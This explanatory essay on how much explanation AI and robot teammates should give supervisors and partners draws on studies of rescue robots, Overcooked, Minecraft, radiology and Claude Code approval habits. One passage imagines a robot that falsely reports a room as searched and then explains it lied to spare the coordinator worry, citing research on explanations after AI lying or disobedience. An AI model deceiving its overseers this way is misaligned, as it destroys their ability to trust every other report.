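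Supervisors could also ask for explanations only when they want them. This saves time, but a person who trusts the machine too much has little reason to ask. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, describe users who skip explanations because the system is usually right or because they think they already know how it works. Their argument about AI agents is theoretical, but it fits the evidence on complacent monitors. They also point out that explanations can overload users before an agent acts and interrupt their attention during the work, and that explanations given afterwards can't prevent harm.

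### Matching the content to the moment

The two sides of the dispute are mostly right about different information. Facts that change during a mission have to be on the live display, but the rest can go in a briefing. The table applies this to the coordinator's robots.

| When | What the supervisor decides | Useful content |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Where to look | Each robot's current task and next step, departures from the plan, and problems it expects |
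| The moment of intervention | Whether to trust the robot, and what to do instead | The main reason, the most doubtful assumption, a picture or reading to check, the likely outcome and the time left |
| Before the mission | How far to rely on the robots | What they do well and badly, which factors they consider, and what has changed since last time |
| After the mission | What to change | The full reasoning behind important decisions, including ones that nobody questioned |

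The evidence is strongest for the moment of intervention, where Mercado and colleagues found gains from showing both reasons and uncertainty. For live monitoring, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports an experiment in which people watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies. They understood the robot and predicted its next state better when its display included projections. Adding information about uncertainty did not help further, perhaps because they had no advice to accept or reject. None of these experiments tested reviews after the mission, so the case for putting full reasoning in a review rests mainly on the lack of time during the mission.

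The coordinator's map might show one line for each robot and open a larger panel when a robot needs a decision. If robot 2 requests permission to cut through a wall, the panel could list the tapping as the reason, warn that the wall may be holding up the ceiling, and show a picture of the crack above it. The coordinator could then refuse without reading how the software weighs heat against sound.

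The panel should open for some high-confidence reports as well as low-confidence ones, because of the problem with the confident drone. It could open for a random one in ten of the high-confidence reports, with the picture or sensor reading attached. If each check took 10 seconds, the checks would add an average of 1 second per interaction, and the best-case fan-out would fall only from 7 to 6.8.

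## How much explanation a teammate needs

A panel like that helps a coordinator who has to approve or refuse a robot's proposals, but it is less useful to one working with robot 2 to find the person tapping behind the wall. The robot listens from one side while the coordinator's crew clears rubble on the other, and the crew has to stop whenever the robot needs quiet. This coordinator mainly needs to know what the robot will do next, early enough to plan the crew's work around it.

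### What a teammate has to know in time

Four kinds of information matter for this sort of work:

- *Intent.* Robot 2 is trying to find where the tapping comes from.
- *Next step.* It will move to the far end of the wall and listen there.
- *Commitment.* It will stay there for two minutes.
- *Requests.* It needs the crew to stop drilling while it listens.

Suppose the coordinator takes 20 seconds to notice a message and 5 to read it, and the crew then needs 60 seconds to stop drilling and move back. (The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative.)

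shortest useful notice = 20 + 5 + 60 = 85 seconds

A request that arrives 30 seconds before the robot starts listening is too late, even if it explains the reason well. If the reason takes another 10 seconds to read, the robot has to send the request 10 seconds earlier.

The robot also has to keep to what it announces. Suppose the crew saves 60 seconds by acting on an announcement that holds, and wastes 120 seconds if the robot changes its mind. If p is the chance that the robot keeps to its plan, acting on the announcement pays when

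p × 60 > (1 − p) × 120

So p must be more than two-thirds. A supervisor can tolerate more changes of plan, because nobody has moved a crew based on them.

Verhagen's thesis claims that an agent's autonomy and its interdependence with people determine what people need to know about it. For example, a robot that steers itself has to tell people where it is going, whereas the driver of a remotely controlled robot already knows. The thesis applies this idea in TEAMS, a system for firefighting robots. The robot proposes an intermediate destination, explains it and drives there by itself, so the operator learns the next step before the robot has finished it.

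The National Academies committee's concept of predictability includes a system's planned actions, their expected outcomes and the system's ability to cope with upcoming situations. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* adds that people must be able to interpret a robot's behaviour easily while working with it.

Much of the research on transparency has people do a supervisor's job, responding to proposals from the automation, so it reveals little about what a teammate needs. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, found this kind of task in six of its studies (35%). For instance, people chose the better of two plans for unmanned vehicles.

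### A rescue robot with four ways of communicating

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, tested a closer kind of teamwork. In their experiment, 72 people each worked with RescueBot, the simulated partner that also appears in the experiment on trust. (It is separate from Verhagen's experiment on moral decisions, which also had 72 participants.) Each pair had ten minutes to find eight injured victims and deliver them in a set order. There were four versions of the robot, with 18 people per version:

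- *Silent.* It only asked for help when it couldn't do something itself.
- *Transparent.* It also reported what it had found, what it was doing and what it had decided.
- *Explainable.* It added reasons to these reports.
- *Adaptive.* It generally gave each reason only once, and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes.

Everyone did the task at two levels of interdependence. At the low level, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and a separate place to take them. At the high level, they shared all eight victims and one drop zone. RescueBot also couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, so it had to ask its partner for help.

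The researchers measured situation awareness by pausing each task twice and asking eight questions about the robot's behaviour. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Version of the robot | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

Most questions had five possible answers, so guessing would get about 20% right. When interdependence was low, people with the silent robot therefore knew almost nothing about what it was doing, and people with any of the other three versions scored more than twice as high. When interdependence was high, even people with the silent robot got over half the questions right, perhaps because the task forced them to watch it. Only the explainable robot produced significantly higher awareness than the silent one.

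These results don't prove that a teammate needs constant explanations. The adaptive robot's score was only two points lower, and the explainable robot wasn't significantly better than the transparent one. A designer could reasonably start by having the robot give each reason once, which takes less reading and may work nearly as well.

Explanations also increased reliance, which the researchers measured as the share of victims that the person found first but RescueBot rescued. People relied more on the explainable and adaptive robots than on the silent one, and more on the adaptive robot than on the transparent one. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman suggest that this may be because the robot explains when it is going to a room to pick up a particular victim, so its partner can leave that victim and do something else.

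Relying more on RescueBot was probably useful here, because it asked for help with tasks it couldn't do instead of getting them wrong. The experiment can't show whether explanations would also have led people to follow a mistaken robot.

People trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one and felt they understood them better. None of the three significantly raised workload. Adding reasons to transparency did not significantly change how much people trusted the robot or how well they felt they understood it.

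### What changed when interdependence was high

High interdependence lowered trust, reliance and performance, and raised workload from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100. These effects may not be due to teaming itself, because the task also changed in the high-interdependence condition. People worked with a less capable robot and a single queue of victims, either of which could have slowed them down.

Reliance fell partly because of how the task was designed. The robot couldn't carry critically injured adults, so it couldn't rescue them however much its partner trusted it. The researchers also used a different set of awareness questions at each level, so the rise from 18% to 56% with the silent robot may partly reflect easier questions.

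The comparison therefore shows what happened when people shared a harder job with a robot that needed more help, but it can't isolate the effect of interdependence. The comparisons between the four robots at the same level are sounder because everyone in them did the same task.

The experiment also gives a reason why awareness may matter more to a teammate. An extra 10 percentage points of awareness went with 1.0 extra point of team performance when interdependence was low, and 2.7 when it was high. If awareness caused the improvement, the 15-point advantage of the explainable robot over the silent one would be worth

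15 × 0.27 = about 4 points of performance

An effect that small would be hard to detect with 18 people per group, which may be why the robot's communication style had no significant effect on performance.

Each message from the person to the robot was also associated with 0.7 extra points of performance when interdependence was high, compared with 0.3 when it was low. People sent more messages in the high-interdependence task, but only if their robot also communicated, so a silent robot may also receive less information from its partner.

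### A partner that didn't keep to its announcements

RescueBot's announcements were fairly dependable because it followed fixed rules. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested an agent whose plans often changed. Thirty-eight people each played four 80-second rounds of the cooking game *Overcooked* with it. Fourteen received no messages from the agent, 14 read its messages as text at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard them in a synthetic voice.

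The agent's messages announced only its current subtask, such as fetching an onion. The paper calls them explanations, but they gave no reasons. Announcing every choice overwhelmed people in a pilot test, so in the final version the agent sent messages mainly when they might affect its partner, such as when the partner was in the way, and waited at least six seconds between them.

The announcements didn't significantly affect performance. People who received them scored 114 points on average, compared with 125 for those who didn't. They did improve faster, by 9.3 points per round compared with 4.6, which Fernandes and Sardinha think may mean that messages help people adapt to the agent. That difference wasn't significant either, and a poor start could explain it. If the averages cover all four rounds, a straight line through the scores gives these estimates:

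| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 125 − 1.5 × 4.6 = 118 | 125 + 1.5 × 4.6 = 132 |
| With messages | 114 − 1.5 × 9.3 = 100 | 114 + 1.5 × 9.3 = 128 |

On these figures, players who received messages started 18 points behind and never quite caught up. Most of the players were experienced gamers, who may have needed little help.

The clearest effect was on how people felt about the agent. People who heard its messages rated their working bond with it 3.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26 for those who read them and 4.65 for those who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to the agent choosing its subtask afresh at every step of the game, which meant it could announce one thing and then do another. Players could overlook these contradictions in the text messages, which some didn't notice until the later rounds, but spoken messages were hard to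 ignore. The synthetic voice may also have put people off, since its quality depended on their browser.

In the comments, one player wanted instead to divide up the tasks and be able to tell the agent to act differently. Another would have preferred "Get out the way" to "I'm trying to serve a plate", because then the player would have known what to do. Messages that requested an action also worked best for the supervisors of search drones.

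Fernandes and Sardinha recommend agents that commit to a plan for longer and model what their partner is doing. An agent can still change its plan, but under Klein and colleagues' compact, it should announce the change before acting on it. An agent that can't do this should probably announce less.

### What, why or what comes next

Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, examined which kind of information helps most. They used a descriptive and a prescriptive display for each of the three levels of transparency (what, why and next). The descriptive displays gave people information for their own decision, while the prescriptive ones steered them towards a choice.

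The 180 participants, in six groups of 30, defended cities from missiles in a simple game. Some missiles were harmless, and moving clouds hid others. In some sessions an aiming agent moved the crosshair, though people could take over at any time. About 80% of the agent's decisions were right.

The table shows how much each display changed people's scores, compared with their own scores without any help. It covers the sessions with a display but no aiming agent. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of threatening missiles that people hit with the share of their hits that were threats.

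| | Prescriptive display | Descriptive display |
|---|---|---|
| What | Shapes marking threats: −0.04 | Priority numbers: +0.05 |
| Why | Squares sized by priority: +0.04 | Paths of the missiles: +0.04 |
| Next | The agent's planned order of targets: −0.08 | Graph of the team's performance: +0.01 |

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that "what" displays led to better performance, that "why" displays increased trust, and that descriptive displays had a more positive effect than prescriptive ones. The conclusion about descriptive displays fits the table, which shows an average change of +0.03 for them and −0.03 for prescriptive displays. The conclusion about performance fits less well. The two "what" groups had the highest scores, but one of them had done slightly better without the display, whereas both "why" displays helped.

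The labels are also debatable. Priority numbers show people which missile to shoot first, which is close to an instruction, and a graph of past performance doesn't show what will happen next.

People who saw the agent's plan did worst in these sessions, but the agent wasn't aiming, so they saw the plan of a partner that wasn't playing. This result may therefore not count against showing teammates the next step. When the agent was aiming, people who saw its plan took control for significantly less time than those in three of the other groups. The plan seems to have helped people leave work to their partner, as RescueBot's explanations did. Since the agent made mistakes, leaving it alone wasn't always the right choice. The six displays didn't differ significantly in their effects on workload or reported situation awareness.

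An earlier experiment by Li, Sun and Miller, which Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman cite, is clearer evidence for keeping messages short. When a person and an agent had to act together, the agent was a more effective partner when it shared only its goals than when it also shared what it knew about the surroundings.

### When explanations damage trust

Giving more reasons can also make a partner look worse. *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 44 people set up simulated computer networks with what they thought was an AI but was really a researcher following a script. The participants moved the cables while their partner configured the devices. One version of the partner only announced when it started and finished each task. The other displayed the commands it was using and explained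 why.

People rated the version that explained less as more trustworthy (1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.77) and more competent (1.84 compared with 1.67). The two versions didn't differ significantly in how well people felt they understood the partner's actions. Only 14% of participants asked for further explanation. Whether the partner asked permission before acting also made no significant difference.

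A likely reason is that the start and finish messages covered what the participants needed. They had to move a cable so their partner could reach the next device, and "finished" was their signal to do it. The commands didn't help with that.

The ratings are strange, however. All four averages are below 2 on a scale where 1 means strong disagreement, so people apparently distrusted both versions of a partner that was doing its job. If 1 actually meant strong agreement, the ratings would make more sense, but the finding would be reversed. The differences are also less than a fifth of a point. For both reasons, the experiment is weak evidence that explanations reduce trust, although it is a useful example of a task where short messages were enough.

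Whether an explanation helps also depends on what the teammate has done. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, asked 156 people to respond to scenarios in which a human or AI teammate explained its actions. Explanations increased trust in an AI that had disobeyed an order but reduced it when the AI had lied.

Suppose the coordinator tells robot 2 to keep going along a corridor and it stops. If it explains that the ceiling has started to move, the coordinator learns that it disobeyed for the sake of their shared goal. But suppose the robot falsely reports a room as searched and later explains that it wanted to save the coordinator from worrying. The coordinator then knows that the false report was deliberate and has to wonder about every other room, a problem the designer can't fix by wording the explanation better.

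People may respond to a scenario differently than they would during real work. Zhang and colleagues also found that people's gender and ethical outlook affected how they saw the AI, so the same explanation may not work equally well for everyone.

### When a teammate needs more

Twelve of the participants in Hauptman and colleagues' experiment later discussed what they would want from an AI teammate in a university's IT team. They wanted more explanation for tasks that were risky, complex or unfamiliar, and they wanted to know how confident the AI was. Several were wary of repetition, and one said a teammate who kept asking the same question would be infuriating.

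They also wanted the messages to appear where the team already communicates, such as its chat channel or job-tracking system. One stressed the need for shared vocabulary. For example, a "computer security survey" is an inspection to a computer scientist but may sound like a questionnaire to a psychologist. This is the same problem as the coordinator's "east wing", and the team should solve it before the work starts.

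*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* reports an experiment in which people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI adviser. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the most detailed explanations were particularly helpful then. This supports giving more detail in doubtful cases, but because the AI was an adviser, it is better evidence about supervisors than teammates. A teammate in the middle of a joint action may have no time to read the details, and then it's safer for both partners to pause first.

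In another spaceflight experiment, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a simulator where the situation keeps changing. It measures performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference separately, which is sensible because a message can improve one without improving the others. In the *Overcooked* experiment, spoken messages weakened the bond with the agent without significantly changing scores, so measuring only scores would have missed the damage.

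When a teammate has no time for reasons during a task, the system can give them afterwards. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes an "after-action explanation", modelled on the debriefs in which human teams go over what happened and what each member was thinking. After the search, the coordinator could learn why robot 2 kept moving along the wall and correct it for next time.

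### What suits each role

The table compares what the two roles need from the same robot.

| | Supervisor | Teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Departures from the plan, the main reason for a proposal, the most doubtful assumption and something to check | The next step, how long the robot will keep to it, what it needs from the partner and any change of plan |
| Timing | When the robot needs a decision, plus some random checks | Before any step that affects the partner, with enough notice to act |
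| Length | One line per robot, with a longer panel for decisions | A few words, plus a short reason when it is new or when the partner has to change course |
| Afterwards | The reasoning behind important decisions | Why plans changed, and where the partners misunderstood each other |

A supervisor needs the system's reasons to help decide whether to step in. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* argues that people can't exercise control accurately and in time without explanations. A teammate needs fewer reasons but more messages, which can take more time in total. In a ten-minute job, a three-second message every 20 seconds takes up 90 seconds, while a supervisor who reads two 20-second panels spends 40 seconds.

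Supervisors and teammates can also get too much or too little explanation. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* warns that a robot's explanations shouldn't bias the operator's decisions, overload the operator, or leave out so much that people misuse the robot or stop using it. Bias is a particular risk with requests because they work by steering the partner. If robot 2 asks the crew to stop drilling, a two-word reason ("tapping heard") gives the coordinator some basis for deciding whether to refuse.

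The evidence for the teammate's column is more limited. It comes mostly from short games with small groups, and none of these experiments gave the same messages to people in both roles. The advice about notice and commitment is based more on reasoning about joint work than on measured performance gains.

The coordinator may change roles several times in an afternoon, so the robot's messages have to change too. Suppose robot 2 is ready to cut through the wall. A coordinator supervising all four robots needs the full panel before approving the cut, but one who has already agreed to it and is standing beside the wall needs only the message "Cutting in two minutes. Move back to the door."

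## How expertise changes the right amount of support

How much a message has to explain depends on what its reader already knows. For a coordinator who has watched crews open walls before, "Cutting in two minutes. Move back to the door" is enough. A coordinator in the first week of the job may not know why the door is the safest place to stand, or whether a crack above it should stop the work. People can also know a lot about the work but little about the machine, or the reverse.

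### Knowing the work and knowing the machine

Task expertise is skill at the work itself, and system familiarity is experience of how a particular system behaves and fails. Suppose a coordinator with 20 years in rescue is using the four robots for the first time, alongside a technician who has run them for a year but has never searched a collapsed building. The coordinator can judge which gaps in the rubble might hold a survivor, but doesn't know that the robots mistake hot pipes for people. The technician knows this but can't judge whether the boiler room is worth searching.

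If support should fill the gaps in what a person knows, these two need different messages from the same robot.

| | New to the robots | Familiar with the robots |
|---|---|---|
| New to rescue work | Short messages, with reasons about both the building and the robot | Reasons about the building, such as why a gap beside a stairwell is worth searching |
| Experienced in rescue work | What the robots get wrong, and signs that it may be happening now | The robot's status and anything unusual |

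This table is a prediction. Most experiments test only its left-hand column because all their participants are first-time users. These experiments therefore show more about task expertise than about familiarity with the system.

### Why guidance can slow an expert down

The best-known reason to give experts less help comes from research on teaching. In 2003, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who already know the subject. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a plain-language summary of their paper, explains the effect in terms of schemas and working memory.

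A schema is organised knowledge that lets someone treat many details as one thing. An experienced coordinator may see a slab leaning on a wall and recognise a kind of space where people survive. A beginner has to consider the slab, the wall, the gap and the cracks one by one, and working memory can hold only a few such items at once. Guidance provides some of the organisation that the beginner lacks. An expert doesn't need the guidance but still has to read it and compare it with existing knowledge, which takes attention.

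Researchers have studied the effect far more in teaching than in work with robots. *A cornerstone of adaptivity*, a 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, covers 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*.

Teachers want guidance to prepare students to manage without it, whereas an employer such as a rescue service wants it to help people make good decisions during the search. A message could help a beginner work faster today without teaching them anything, so the effect of guidance needs to be tested on people at work.

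### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in two experiments with Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. A person and a simulated robot had to build a house together. The robot showed either nothing about its decisions, a short status line, or a full decision tree with every condition it checked, every action it could choose, and the current path highlighted.

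In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display without taking part, and the researchers paused every two minutes to ask them questions. Neither display improved people's perception of what was going on, probably because they could already see both players' views. Both displays improved their understanding of how the robot made decisions, the tree more than the status line. Compared with no explanation, only the tree made people significantly better at predicting what the robot would do.

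In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 each built a house that needed 89 blocks and fittings, including doors and stairs. The robot collected wood and stone, made some of the tools and parts, and left them in a shared chest, but it couldn't build. Each person first built the house alone, then built it three times with the robot, once with each display. The researchers told the participants that there were three different robots, though all three ran the same program.

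Paleja and colleagues found two clusters in the times people took to build alone. They called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, so the novices weren't complete beginners.

Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with no explanation. The decision tree gave them no such benefit, and they were significantly slower with it than with the status line. Experts were slower with explanations than without. The researchers pooled the two displays for that comparison, so we can't tell whether the status line alone would have slowed experts down.

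A simple calculation shows how the same display can help one group and hinder the other. Suppose that, without a display, a novice wastes 6 seconds working out what the robot is up to, and an expert wastes 1. Reading the status line takes 2 seconds and reading the tree takes 8. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| | Status line | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 6 − 2 = 4 seconds saved | 8 − 6 = 2 seconds lost |
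| Expert | 2 − 1 = 1 second lost | 8 − 1 = 7 seconds lost |

Paleja and colleagues explain the experts' loss in much the same way. They had programmed the robot to be helpful, so an experienced player could probably predict what it would do. Some participants also saw the robot's estimate of what they were doing. Experts who saw this extra information were slower than those who didn't, which fits the idea that reading slowed them down.

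Both groups nevertheless rated the robot as more intelligent and felt closer to it when it showed its decision tree than when it explained nothing. In the supplement by Paleja and colleagues, workload ratings didn't differ between the displays, so the experts apparently didn't notice the extra effort the explanations took. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen the tree, which didn't speed up either group.

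### How far the house-building result goes

The novices' result probably reflects a lack of time to use the tree while building, rather than an inability to read it. According to the supplement, participants had to answer questions to show that they could read a tree before using it.

Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. Paleja and colleagues divided people into experts and novices after seeing their building times, and each group was small. The experts were students who were quick at a game, which is very different from having 20 years of experience in rescue work. The robot followed simple rules, with only four possible outcomes in each decision tree, and participants never had to catch it making a serious mistake.

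The second experiment also tested only teammates. The people in the first experiment were closer to supervisors, since they watched the robot and had to understand it. The decision tree helped them most, and reading it didn't delay them because they had nothing else to do. This suggests that role matters as well as expertise, but the two experiments used different people and measures, and the first didn't compare experts with novices.

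In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, Zhou (2023) tested whether people with different levels of gaming expertise need different amounts of explanation. Forty-two people did a simulated search and rescue task with an agent whose explanations were either more or less detailed. Zhou sorted the participants into three levels of expertise based on how often they said they played games and how well they did in a practice task.

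Zhou found no evidence that matching the amount of detail to expertise would improve people's experience. The experiment averaged only 14 people per level, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Gaming skill may also be the wrong kind of expertise to measure, because quick reactions don't help anyone decide which victim to rescue first. Zhou did find that people with a higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations, which is a reason to keep messages short for busy people.

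### Doctors who receive explained advice

Medical experiments can recruit people with years of expertise. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have much less training in reading them. Each physician reviewed eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. In half the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the evidence.

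The arrows raised the non-specialists' accuracy by 5.66%. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which wasn't statistically significant. This pattern resembles expertise reversal but doesn't establish it, because the two gains differ by only about two points and Gaube and colleagues' model included no test of whether that difference was real. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were right almost 95% of the time with arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help them a good deal too.

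The advice was also always correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. Accuracy would therefore rise whether the arrows helped physicians see the evidence or merely made the advice more persuasive. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice. So the non-specialists' gain shows that explanations helped them accept good advice, but it doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

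Other medical studies have had mixed results on whether experts or non-experts gain more from AI assistance. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies. In nine, AI assistance improved the performance of both groups by similar amounts. Non-experts gained more in six, and experts gained more in two. Results for explanations were also mixed: they improved performance in five of 13 studies, worsened it in two and made no difference in six.

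A recent experiment goes against the idea that experts should get less detail. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI support. The other groups received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

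Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning did best, even though the reasoning averaged almost 190 words. They were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without support, and 7.2 points more often than those who got a diagnosis with little explanation. Specialists working on cases from their own fields also did about 13 points better with the reasoning than without support.

Part of this gain came from better advice, because the AI was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. In cases where the advice was equally good in every format, Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage for step-by-step reasoning. But it seemed to help radiologists decide when to disagree with the AI. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 80% of the time with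 the list of five.

### When an explanation is redundant

These results make more sense if explanations help experts mainly when they contain something the expert doesn't already know and can check. An experienced Minecraft player could guess what the robot would do, so the tree was mostly redundant. A radiologist with a difficult scan may not have thought of the AI's diagnosis, and can compare each step of its reasoning with the image. This is also consistent with licensed nuclear operators doing better when their displays showed small automatic devices, since even an expert can't know what a hidden device is doing.

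Explanations that only point to a place on an image may help specialists less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Highlighting the parts of the scan behind the prediction as well raised it to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further gain.

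Even specialists in the same field vary in how much explanations help them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that explanations raised 76 dermatologists' average accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI advice alone. But 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Letting each dermatologist choose the level of detail would suit this group better than setting one level for everyone.

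Experts may also be better able than beginners to use information to check advice. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's confidence in its advice was low. In two others, experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. A beginner who reads that "the wall may be holding up the ceiling" might not know how to check, while an experienced coordinator would look at which way the beams run.

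Task expertise could therefore reduce the amount of support a teammate should get and increase the amount a supervisor should get. An expert teammate needs less help, and reading explanations takes time away from the work, while an expert supervisor can make more use of the evidence behind a doubtful recommendation. No experiment has tested this directly by giving the same explanations to experts and novices in both roles.

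### What experts and trainees ask for

Interviews with people who use AI at work support the distinction between reasons and material for checking. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. The six in healthcare were physicians who made the final decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. Experts wanted brief signals that could quickly support or challenge their judgement. Less experienced workers wanted fuller reasons that would help them learn to think through a case.

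The tools didn't make this distinction. One radiologist complained that "Right now, it's all the same," and later sketched separate designs for experts and trainees. The same radiologist wanted the system to warn of conditions that could make it unreliable, such as the thickness of the image slices. Several participants also wanted to know which alternatives the system had considered. So experts wanted fewer reasons for things they already knew and more information about how the system might be wrong, as we would expect from the table of messages for the coordinator and the technician.

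Besides expertise, it mattered whether people had to explain a decision to someone else. Bank staff who told customers about automated loan decisions needed reasons they could pass on, such as what an applicant could change to get approval next time. An experienced loan officer needs these as much as a new one, because it is the customer who lacks the information. Similarly, a rescue coordinator might need a robot's reasons to explain to a family why nobody is searching the east wing.

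Only a few people expressed these wishes, and Paleja's builders show that people can prefer explanations that don't help them. But acting on these wishes would take little effort. A tool could start with a short warning and let trainees open the full reasoning.

### How people change as they get used to an agent

Familiarity with a system is easier to study in people who use the same AI agent every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, but users could let it act without asking.

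New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.)

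Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each step beforehand, so they rarely have to stop the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for the coordinator's robots, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. A person who approves every step can refuse one without interrupting, so interruptions should rise when approvals stop. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing information, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct it or supply missing information in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32). People who reach 750 sessions may also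 have trusted the agent more from the start.

Giving up approvals may lose less than expected. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent. Each session included one request for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, although developers should be able to recognize such a command.

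The agent's "auto mode", in which software decides which actions to block, would have stopped 89% of those commands. Anthropic made this mode the default on most plans in August 2026, so later approval figures will partly reflect the new setting. The test suggests that neither kind of experience protects people who have stopped reading. Asking an experienced developer about two doubtful commands a day would be more useful than asking about every command.

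### Knowing the work matters more than knowing how to code

Anthropic also tried to measure task expertise in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which accounting rules a program had to follow.

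| | Novices | More skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per instruction | About 5 | About 12 (experts) |
| Sessions that clearly succeeded | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Sessions in trouble that still clearly succeeded | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Sessions in trouble that the user abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so people needed a working knowledge of the task more than mastery of it. Working in software made much less difference. People in software jobs clearly succeeded in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs.

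The ratings may exaggerate the value of expertise. Users were rated as experts partly because they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. A user could therefore look like a novice because the session went badly, even if the agent was at fault. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar value, but that doesn't remove this problem.

Still, the figures for sessions in trouble are relevant to supervisors, who are needed most when things go wrong. A user who knows the accounting rules can tell the agent what to fix, while one who doesn't may know that something is wrong but not what to ask for. Among novices whose sessions were in trouble, 19% gave up before the agent had written any code.

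### Supervising takes skill that it doesn't build

A supervisor needs enough expertise to catch bad decisions and leave good ones alone. In the earlier example, a robot wrongly reported 2% of rooms as empty, a missed victim cost 1,000 units, each check cost 5, and each false alarm cost 200. If a supervisor wrongly rejects 5% of the correct reports, checking breaks even when

0.02 × catch rate × 1,000 = 5 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 200

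The catch rate then has to be 74%. If the supervisor wrongly rejects only 1% of correct reports, the catch rate has to be 35%. If a beginner and an experienced coordinator both caught 60% of the errors, but the beginner raised five times as many false alarms, only the experienced coordinator would be worth having as a checker.

Supervisors get little practice at making the judgements they have to check, as Bainbridge observed of control rooms. The same may be true of people who direct AI agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who worked this way for years would get plenty of practice at planning software but very little at writing it.

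People don't always need the skills that automation takes over. An accountant can direct an agent without learning Python, because the mistakes that matter most to an accountant are in the accounts. A rescue coordinator doesn't need to be able to steer a robot by hand if someone else can. But people need to keep the skills they use to recognise and correct a failure, which for the coordinator include assessing a damaged building.

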